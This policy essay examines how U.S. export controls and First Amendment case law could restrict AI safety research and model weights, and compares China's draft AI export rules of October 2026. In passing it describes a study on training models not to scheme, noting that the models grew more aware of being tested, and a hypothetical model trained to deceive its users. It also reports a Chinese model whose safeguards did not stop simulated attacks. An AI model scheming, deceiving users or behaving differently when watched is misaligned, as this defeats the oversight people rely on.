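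BIS later controlled advanced AI chips, but never deep learning or reinforcement learning as such. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised Commerce for failing to carry out the 2018 law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. BIS now has an Emerging Technology Division that studies technologies for possible control, including whether other countries already have them.

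Most AI methods are already available outside the United States. Researchers around the world publish and teach reinforcement learning, for example, so a licence requirement on unpublished American versions would do little to keep the basic method from anyone. Restricting open model weights has the same problem. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, has pointed out that their risks would persist if other countries able to develop such models did not restrict them too.

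### A temporary control on satellite-imagery software

Between the notice and its 2025 entry for weights, BIS placed only one control on a specific kind of AI software, and it was very narrow. BIS used the 0Y521 series, which holds temporary entries for items that the control list does not otherwise cover. (The Y stands for the letter that gives the type of item, so software goes under 0D521.) Commerce can add an item if the Departments of Defense and State agree that it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control.

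In January 2020 BIS added software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model that is good at recognising patterns in images, to find objects in satellite images and similar data. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the control applied only to software that did all of the following:

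- let the user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, through a graphical interface
- adjusted those examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation
- trained the network on them
- found the same kind of object in other images by matching rotation patterns

The entry therefore did not cover a program without the graphical interface, even if it identified tanks accurately. Exporters needed a licence to send software that met the whole description to any country except Canada.

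The control took effect the day BIS published it, and BIS took comments afterwards. ECRA exempts export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first. A temporary entry expires after a year unless BIS extends it, up to a total of three years (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2020). BIS extended this one twice. In June 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave 6 January 2023 as the date the software would become EAR99 and listed no amendment after January 2022, so the control seems to have lapsed.

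BIS could use the same route for a safety technique with an obvious military use, such as an automated method for finding attacks that make models ignore their safeguards. A team that had kept its software private would then need a licence to send it to London.

### Letters and informal requests

Commerce can act even faster by letter. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the June 2026 letter, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Just Security notes that such letters often come before wider public restrictions.

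A letter of this kind could not restrict the results of fundamental research, but a lab facing large penalties and a 90-minute deadline would probably hold a paper back while its lawyers considered the question.

The Anthropic letter had another weakness. Section 1758 allows Commerce to impose interim controls by letter, but only on technology "identified pursuant to" an interagency process that includes public comment. BIS's head told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter. Commerce could argue that the public had its chance to comment in 2018, when BIS listed AI as a category, but that argument is weak because BIS was asking how to identify emerging technologies and did not identify any.

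The government can also ask a lab to hold back research voluntarily. Mayer Brown reports that in June 2026 another AI developer first released its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A request to delay a paper would have no legal force, but a lab that wanted good relations with Commerce might agree, and the authors would have no order to challenge in court.

### Rewriting the exclusions

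BIS could control a published paper only by narrowing the exclusion for published information. It has already done this for some encryption software and, since 2020, for certain firearm files.

BIS could write a similar exception for model weights or for code that attacks computer systems. It could also narrow the fundamental research exclusion, perhaps by removing the results of some dangerous-capability evaluations from it. NSDD-189 favours classification for controlling federally funded fundamental research, but a president can replace that directive.

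An amendment could apply to later exports of material that is already public. An American who emailed a newly controlled paper to Beijing might then need a licence, even though readers there would already have copies. The rule would be much more effective against papers awaiting publication because it could stop readers from getting them at all, but this would also make it look more like censorship.

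### Contracts and classification

The government has more control over research it pays for. Pentagon contracts often require contractors to get approval before releasing unclassified information about the work, except on projects that officials have agreed are fundamental research. This requirement can prevent a paper from being published, but after publication the requirement can do little more than support a claim against whoever broke the agreement.

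Courts have sometimes enforced such agreements even though they restrict speech. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he published without the review he had agreed to. But an ordinary research contract differs from a job with access to secrets. In 1991 a federal court in Washington struck down a clause that let health officials block Stanford researchers from publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart. A lab that objects to a publication clause could cite that decision in court, but declining the funding would be easier.

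Classification makes it a crime to disclose certain information without authority. The current executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. Officials could classify a government test of whether a model can design weapons, but not an alignment method that a company developed with its own money and staff. They can sometimes reclassify a document after its release, but this does not retrieve the copies people already have.

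Two laws let the government restrict information developed privately. The Patent Office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, even if the government had no part in the invention. A lab would face this risk if it tried to patent a safety method. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data can include private work on nuclear weapons, but Congress has created no such category for AI.

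### The law on "informational materials"

Before a court considered the Constitution, it would probably ask whether Congress had already ruled out the restriction. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which presidents use for most sanctions, does not let them regulate or prohibit exports of "information or informational materials" in any format. This limit, known as the Berman Amendment, lists publications, films, photographs, tapes and compact discs among its examples.

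The U.S. government has relied on this limit in its own defense. In litigation over sanctions related to the International Criminal Court, it cited the exemption in *Government's Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) while arguing that the plaintiffs did not face prosecution for protected speech.

Sources differ on whether export controls have the same limit. Harvard Law Review says it applies to IEEPA but not to the EAR. That is true of the regulations, but ECRA has its own version. Section 1758 bars Commerce from using its emerging-technology powers to control any technology that the IEEPA exemptions describe, and 50 U.S.C. § 4813(b) applies a similar limit to the act's export powers more generally. Both provisions would help an author if BIS removed the exclusion for published information.

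The limit has gaps, however. The Treasury reads it as covering only finished works, which would leave out private advice and perhaps a half-written draft. The Berman Amendment also does not protect exports that the government controlled under the Export Administration Act of 1979 for national security, or to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. Congress repealed most of that act in 2018, and lawyers could disagree about whether controls under ECRA now take its place. Under either reading, an ordinary alignment paper would have a strong claim to protection, while an unpublished guide to growing a listed virus would not.

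Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June letter. It argued that the directive exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports, and that the models were informational materials. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

An order that stops someone from publishing is a "prior restraint", and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

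*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the best-known case in which the government temporarily stopped the publication of a technical article. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and a federal judge in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction. He thought publication could cause immediate and irreparable harm by helping other countries build the bomb, and he relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically authorised such an injunction.

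About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so the decision does not bind other courts.

A safety paper would seldom involve facts like those. The government would have to show that a particular text posed a specific and severe danger, without the help of a statute like the Atomic Energy Act. It might meet that standard for a paper that described a new way to make a pathogen more contagious, but not for one on detecting deception in a chatbot, even if a rival developer could use the method to make a better product.

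### The encryption cases

The EAR themselves have led to constitutional challenges, mostly over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code for an encryption method he had invented, but the regulations required him to get a licence first. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled 2–1 in his favour. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection from delay. The panel did not decide whether object code was speech.

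*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* is not binding precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. The opinion would have been binding in California, where several leading AI labs are located.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

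However, the court did not strike down the export rules, and sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, the government can restrict speech to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, if it does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that both source and object code could be speech between programmers. It still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the ban was aimed at what the program did. A court may therefore accept that code is speech and still uphold restrictions on publishing it.

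### The printable-gun cases

Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for printing guns, has fought both federal and state restrictions. In 2013 the State Department told it to take its files offline because posting them might break the arms rules (ITAR). The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to let it post the files while the case continued. The court thought the possible harm to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company, and did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The federal government settled in 2018, but New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to people without a gun manufacturer's licence, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts.

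In February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against the company Defense Distributed in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent. To decide whether code is covered, a court has to look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. The company had described its files too vaguely for the court to apply this test, and had declined a chance to add more detail.

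The opinion rejects Junger's comparison of code to music. The judges reasoned that a musical score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something without conveying an idea. They preferred to compare code to aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as technical tools even though they contain information.

The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. In August 2026 Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", arguing that the Third Circuit's test conflicts with those of other appeals courts (Defense Distributed, 2026). The Court has never settled the question.

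### Papers, source code and weights

A prose paper has the strongest protection. It remains speech even if readers could use its contents, and a licence requirement that prevented its publication would be a prior restraint. Private advice to a foreign organisation has less protection. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even about settling disputes peacefully, but the ban left people free to speak independently. The government could cite that case to defend limits on advising a foreign military, but the case would give it much less support for restricting a paper addressed to the public.

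Source code that accompanies an interpretability paper would probably qualify as protected speech even under the Third Circuit's test, because researchers read it to check exactly what the authors did. A program that breaks into servers is easier to regulate, because a court applying intermediate scrutiny could uphold a limit aimed at the break-ins.

Model weights are the hardest case because no binding decision addresses them. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, advised the government that it might have to tailor any rules for open models to satisfy the First Amendment. EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption, but accepts that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules.

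The argument for protecting weights is strongest when researchers share them as evidence. Suppose a team trains a small model to deceive its users and publishes the weights so that others can test their lie detectors on it. The paper describes the deception, but other scientists need the weights to check the claim and study how the deception works. People can't read weights directly, but researchers can analyse them with software and learn something the team meant to show them. Corley supports this argument because the Second Circuit was willing to protect object code, which is also hard for people to read.

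An essay in Lawfare disputes the claim that the source-code cases protect weights. A programmer chooses each line of source code and can use it to explain an idea to another programmer. An automated training process sets the weights, and most people who download them want to run the model, not to learn what its developers think. On this view, the weights are closer to an engine than to an article about engines. That a model produces language does not settle whether its weights are protected, because a rule could restrict copying the model without restricting anything that it or its users write.

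The argument against protection is stronger for a commercial model that people download only to use than for the deceptive research model, and the Third Circuit's test allows a court to treat the two differently. Even if weights count as speech, the government could probably defend a narrow control on models that give substantial help with making biological weapons. A rule that let officials refuse a licence for any model, without clear standards or a deadline, would be much easier to challenge.

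## Should export rules treat safety research differently from other AI research?

The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to restrict safety papers, but BIS could still loosen its rules, or tighten them for much of what researchers share privately. The EAR have no category for safety research, so they treat an unpublished way to stop a model from lying the same as an unpublished way to make it write better advertisements. OpenAI and a few lawyers want special permission for some safety work. Others worry that an unfriendly developer could use research that makes models more powerful as well as safer.

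### Leaving the exclusions alone

The existing exclusions protect open safety research without anyone having to define "safety research". A published paper on detecting deception is excluded whether or not an official agrees that it is about safety, and it remains excluded if the method later turns out to have commercial uses.

The National Academies' 2022 report *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* concluded that America's lead depends on open research and on attracting talented people, and that restricting a technology works less well once other countries can develop it themselves. It argued that the government should manage specific risks instead of relying mainly on restricting whole technologies. In 2024, NTIA similarly recommended monitoring open model weights but not restricting them for the time being. Neither body treated AI safety research separately, so their conclusions support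 the general exclusions rather than a privilege for safety researchers.

Americans also have a reason to want foreign developers to read safety research. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that the model completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If Moonshot learned to build better safeguards, everyone the model could be used against would benefit, though less than if the model were closed, because users can strip the safeguards from open weights.

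The exclusions help much less with work that would be dangerous to publish, such as a detailed marking guide on a listed virus. The case for keeping the exclusions unchanged also depends on two factual claims: that controlling research has serious downsides, and that openness gives rivals little they wouldn't get anyway. The evidence for both is weaker than people on either side tend to assume.

### What controls have cost research

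The Government Accountability Office studied export compliance at nine universities in 2020, visiting them to interview officials and comparing their practices with government guidelines. University officials complained that guidance from Commerce and State did not properly address problems more common on campus than in industry, such as deciding what counts as fundamental research. These complaints are good evidence of confusion, but the office did not estimate how many projects or collaborations the universities had given up, and nine selected universities can't represent all the others. The National Academies' report, an expert judgement based on existing research and testimony, did not measure lost research either.

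MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, about 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born, and many of these researchers will have green cards or citizenship by now, which takes them outside the deemed-export rule. Still, a BIS licence requirement for unpublished alignment methods would affect a large part of the workforce at many labs.

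Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 still were. The United States introduced its main chip controls in the middle of that period, so those controls evidently did not cause a mass departure. The figure doesn't include younger researchers who chose not to come, and losing them may be the greater harm.

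The clearest observed harm came from the letter to Anthropic in June 2026. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, businesses and government users in allied countries lost the company's two best models without warning and had no contractual remedy. Outside safety researchers testing the models through the public interface also lost access, including Americans, because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. These losses came from a licence requirement on access to models, so they provide little evidence about what a narrower control on research findings would do.

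Most other claims about deterred research are predictions. For example, the Tech Policy Press opinion piece *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* warns that adding dozens of AI companies to the Entity List could discourage research and business collaboration. This prediction is plausible, given how the IEEE reacted to the listing of Huawei.

### How much open research has helped rivals

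Chinese developers use American safety research. In 2022 Anthropic researchers published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles, and a model then does much of the judging of which answers follow the principles best. Anthropic presented it as a way to make models harmless with less human labour. In its 2024 technical report on its V3 model, DeepSeek wrote that it had used Constitutional AI for open-ended tasks, with V3 voting on its own answers, and that this had significantly improved the model's performance in subjective evaluations.

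An earlier DeepSeek model, released in January 2024, used direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers had published the year before. This method trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, without first building a second model to score answers. It is a simpler way of training models on human preferences, a technique that began as alignment research.

So the worry has a real basis, and it applies to safety work as well as to AI research in general. The size of the benefit is much less clear, because neither example shows how many months DeepSeek saved or whether its engineers would have found something similar themselves. Both examples also come from one part of the field, methods for training a model to behave as people want. There is no comparable evidence that published work on interpretability or dangerous-capability tests has made a rival's models stronger.

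Information has also travelled from China to the United States. DeepSeek published a training method called group relative policy optimisation in 2024, and American researchers at the Allen Institute for AI have since used it to train their own models. A country that stopped its researchers from publishing might still have access to foreign papers, but it would have less reason to expect foreign researchers to keep publishing.

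People sometimes cite a different case, which Reuters reported in 2024, in which researchers linked to China's military built a tool on an early version of Meta's Llama model. This case is evidence about open weights rather than safety research, because Meta released Llama as a general-purpose model and controlling safety papers would not have changed the outcome.

### Tighter rules for findings that raise capabilities

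If some safety findings help rivals build better models, one option is to control those findings more strictly. No organisation appears to have published a proposal for an export rule aimed specifically at safety research of this kind.

The nearest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much broader. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would restrict research that advances AI capabilities, as well as large training runs. It argues that better methods can make models more capable without more computing, so a limit on computing alone would gradually stop working. It cites the deemed-export rule as one precedent for controlling research and suggests that governments could begin with publication and funding. The treaty aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, rather than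 to keep one country ahead of another.

The strongest argument for a tighter rule is that publication can't be undone. Suppose a lab finds that a method for making models more honest also halves the cost of training them. Publishing the method gives every developer the cheaper training, including those who leave out the honesty improvements. The researchers' good intentions don't limit what readers can do with it. A licensing delay would at least give someone time to consider this before publication.

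A licensing rule that applied only to safety research would treat the same finding differently depending on which team made it. Suppose an alignment team and a product team at the same lab independently find the same cheaper way to train a model. Only the alignment team would need a licence to discuss it with a colleague in Paris. Labs could get round the rule by moving people to a different team or dropping the word "safety" from a project's description.

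Requiring a licence for safety research that improves general performance would also discourage researchers from measuring whether their methods do so. Those measurements help other labs judge whether they can adopt a safety method without making their models worse. A sensible rule would have to cover any finding that raises capabilities by a certain amount, whoever made it, so it would not need to mention safety research separately.

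### A licence exception for testing dangerous capabilities

The proposals to loosen the rules are more specific. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House to direct BIS and the State Department's arms-export office to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports "related to AI safety work" in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive domains (Lehane, 2025). If the agencies thought no authorisation was necessary, OpenAI wanted them to confirm it. The stated aim was to let American companies test models with vetted staff without a lengthy licensing process.

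OpenAI has an obvious interest in this request, which is one bullet point in a letter mostly about electricity and data centres. The letter gives no example of a test that export rules delayed or prevented.

About five weeks later, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) made the argument in more detail. Many leading biosecurity experts who could help American labs are citizens of countries such as Canada and Britain. A licence can take a month or more, but competition pushes labs to finish their tests in weeks. A lab in this position can delay its product, use only US citizens and test less well, or risk breaking the law. The three lawyers worry most that it will decide to test less.

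Bloomfield and colleagues propose that BIS and the State Department publish guidance on which licences to use, with guaranteed response times. The guidance would also confirm that a good-faith test is not illegal "support" for a biological weapons programme. An American researcher who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen could currently worry that this counts as such support, although Bloomfield and colleagues think the answer should be that the researcher has done nothing wrong.

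The agencies would then create a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the arms rules, for approved organisations doing biosecurity tests and fixing the problems they find. The suggested conditions include:

- limiting the exception to people from specified low-risk countries
- screening staff and having biosecurity protocols
- keeping records of evaluations for the government to review
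- regular audits

Existing rules already let labs share some controlled technology without applying for a licence each time. Some biological technology needs no licence for members of the Australia Group, and BIS can issue a multi-year authorisation that lets a lab share technology repeatedly with named people. A lab with a stable team could therefore apply once and plan around the wait. But the unpublished details of growing a listed pathogen generally need a licence even for Canada, and a multi-year authorisation helps little when a lab discovers halfway through a test that it needs a virologist who isn't named in it. The arms rules are even less flexible, because their exemptions for close allies exclude controlled information on biological agents.

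The main objection is that the exception would loosen control over the information the rules exist to protect. A marking guide that explains how to grow a dangerous virus is just as useful to a terrorist when a safety team wrote it. The proposed conditions address much of this objection, since the exception would cover only sharing with screened experts, not publication. But the conditions might favour large companies, which can afford the audits, over a three-person evaluation group that does equally careful work.

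Bloomfield and colleagues also recognise that export controls can encourage testing. A developer might be responsible for an export if its public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, so it has a reason to test the model before release. An exception limited to testing and repair would preserve that reason because it would not excuse the developer for what the model does after release.

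This change has the strongest case of those proposed because it covers material that can need a licence and doesn't affect published work. But it lacks a documented example of an evaluation that went badly because of export rules. BIS could find out how common the problem is by asking labs, in confidence, which tests they have narrowed or postponed.

### Is learning from human feedback safety research?

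An exception for biosecurity tests is fairly easy to define because the control list already names the pathogens, but one for all "AI safety research" would be much harder, as the history of one training method shows.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way for a machine to learn from human preferences. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which came closer to what they wanted. A program learned to predict people's choices, and the robot practised whatever that program scored highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Several of the researchers worked on AI safety, and they wanted to give machines goals that nobody knows how to write down as a formula.

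OpenAI later applied the same idea to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model followed instructions better, which also made it more useful. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a similar method later that year.

Whether an exemption would have covered the method depends on how BIS worded it. If the exemption depended on the researchers' purpose, the 2017 work would probably have qualified. But the 2022 work had both a safety purpose and a commercial one, and almost any company could say the same about training a chatbot to do what customers ask. If the test were the researchers' main purpose, BIS would have to guess at their motives. If the exemption excluded research that improved a model's performance, it would have covered neither the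 2022 method nor much of what alignment researchers do, since a model that understands what people want is usually a better product.

More recent work raises the same problem. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, reported on training models not to scheme, which here means secretly working against what their developers or users want. They taught the models a written set of rules against covert behaviour and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. In a range of tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. (The models also became more likely to notice that they were being tested, so part of the fall may not reflect better behaviour in ordinary use.)

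Few people would deny that this is safety research, but it has other uses. A company that pays for an AI agent also wants it to report truthfully whether it finished the job. The technique works with other rules too, whoever sets them, so a government could use it to train a model to follow a censor's instructions more reliably.

The narrower proposals largely avoid the difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exception that would cover "mitigations", so an approved lab could show a British expert the controlled biological material it uses to train a model to refuse dangerous questions. The training method would normally be EAR99, so the lab could discuss it with the expert without an exception.

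A broad exemption for safety research would make the most difference for recipients on the Entity List or in embargoed countries, because American researchers can already share most unpublished alignment methods with colleagues in friendly countries. Mistakes about what counts as safety research would also matter most with those recipients. BIS would do better to name permitted activities, such as reporting a dangerous flaw to the developer that can fix it, than to exempt the whole field.

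### Judging a finding by its content

Another approach is to judge research by what the recipient would learn, whether or not it is labeled safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) applies a test of this kind to joint research, assessing how far cooperation on a subject could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification (ways to check that a country or company is keeping an agreement about AI) and shared protocols for safety work may be suitable areas for cooperation.

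The paper advises on choosing subjects for cooperation and does not propose an export rule. No organisation appears to have drafted a licensing test for safety findings along these lines, although BIS's control list already sets controls by content for chips and pathogens.

The question's focus on particular subjects matters because American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI more than those of any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most common foreign partner and has kept that position. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so even a complete ban on joint papers would leave most of the field's output readable in China.

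A content test handles the hard cases sensibly. A method for detecting deception would stay uncontrolled, because it reveals little about how to build a stronger model. The marking guide on a listed virus would stay controlled, even if a safety institute wrote it. If learning from human feedback were discovered today, its control status would depend on how much it improves a model and whether rivals already know it, so nobody would have to decide whether it counted as safety research.

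It is hard to write a rule for a training method that hasn't been discovered yet. BIS can control chips above a certain speed because engineers know how to measure speed. For a training method, it might measure how much the method reduces the computing needed to reach a given test score. But researchers often learn that figure only after expensive experiments, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. A rule can also be too narrow. BIS's temporary control on satellite-imagery software was so specific that it did not cover a program without a graphical interface.

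Such a rule would also affect ordinary engineering far more than safety research, because most engineers at an AI company are paid to improve performance, and most training methods are found in their work. Until someone can describe a dangerous method precisely enough to put it on a list, the existing controls on pathogens, chips and hacking tools are the more workable content test.

### China's draft rules of October 2026

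China has proposed a system that relies heavily on content. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies have to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control.

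According to the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world. BIS used the same training threshold in its 2025 control on model weights. The ranking is an odd test for an exporter because a model can drop out of the top ten, and so stop being restricted, when a competitor releases a better one.

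The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 荣 explains that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is exempt despite its high ranking because DeepSeek has released the full weights. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which exceed two trillion parameters, are also exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above that size but isn't exempt because it is closed.

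This resembles the American exclusion for published information, but the two differ for material not yet public. An American lab can take most unpublished technology outside the EAR by posting it, without telling anyone first. Under the Chinese draft, a company would need a licence to open-source a restricted technology for the first time. In answers to reporters published by the state broadcaster 央视新闻 (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026), the ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing, issued almost as soon as a company applies. Even so, the ministry would know about each release in advance, and slowing down an existing licensing process would be easier than creating one.

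The draft has no exemption for safety research. The ministry presents the controls as a safety measure, meant partly to keep AI under human control. The draft lists using AI to generate and alter malicious code as a prohibited technology, and AI-assisted searching for software flaws as a restricted one. Chinese researchers who test models for hacking ability could need either technology. The ministry's answers do not mention an allowance for reporting flaws abroad, which the American rules include.

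The draft is also more generous than the EAR in that it would make automatic licences available for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards, whatever the subject. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and that access to models through websites, apps and programming interfaces would not count as an export. It also cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, so more rules may follow after these are final.

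If China adopts the draft as it stands, a joint alignment project between an American university and Zhipu could get its Chinese licence almost automatically. The American researchers would still face a presumption of denial for any unpublished code or technology that is subject to the EAR. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel for advanced AI. These may help officials warn each other about a dangerous model, but they do not permit private researchers to send Zhipu the details of a flaw.
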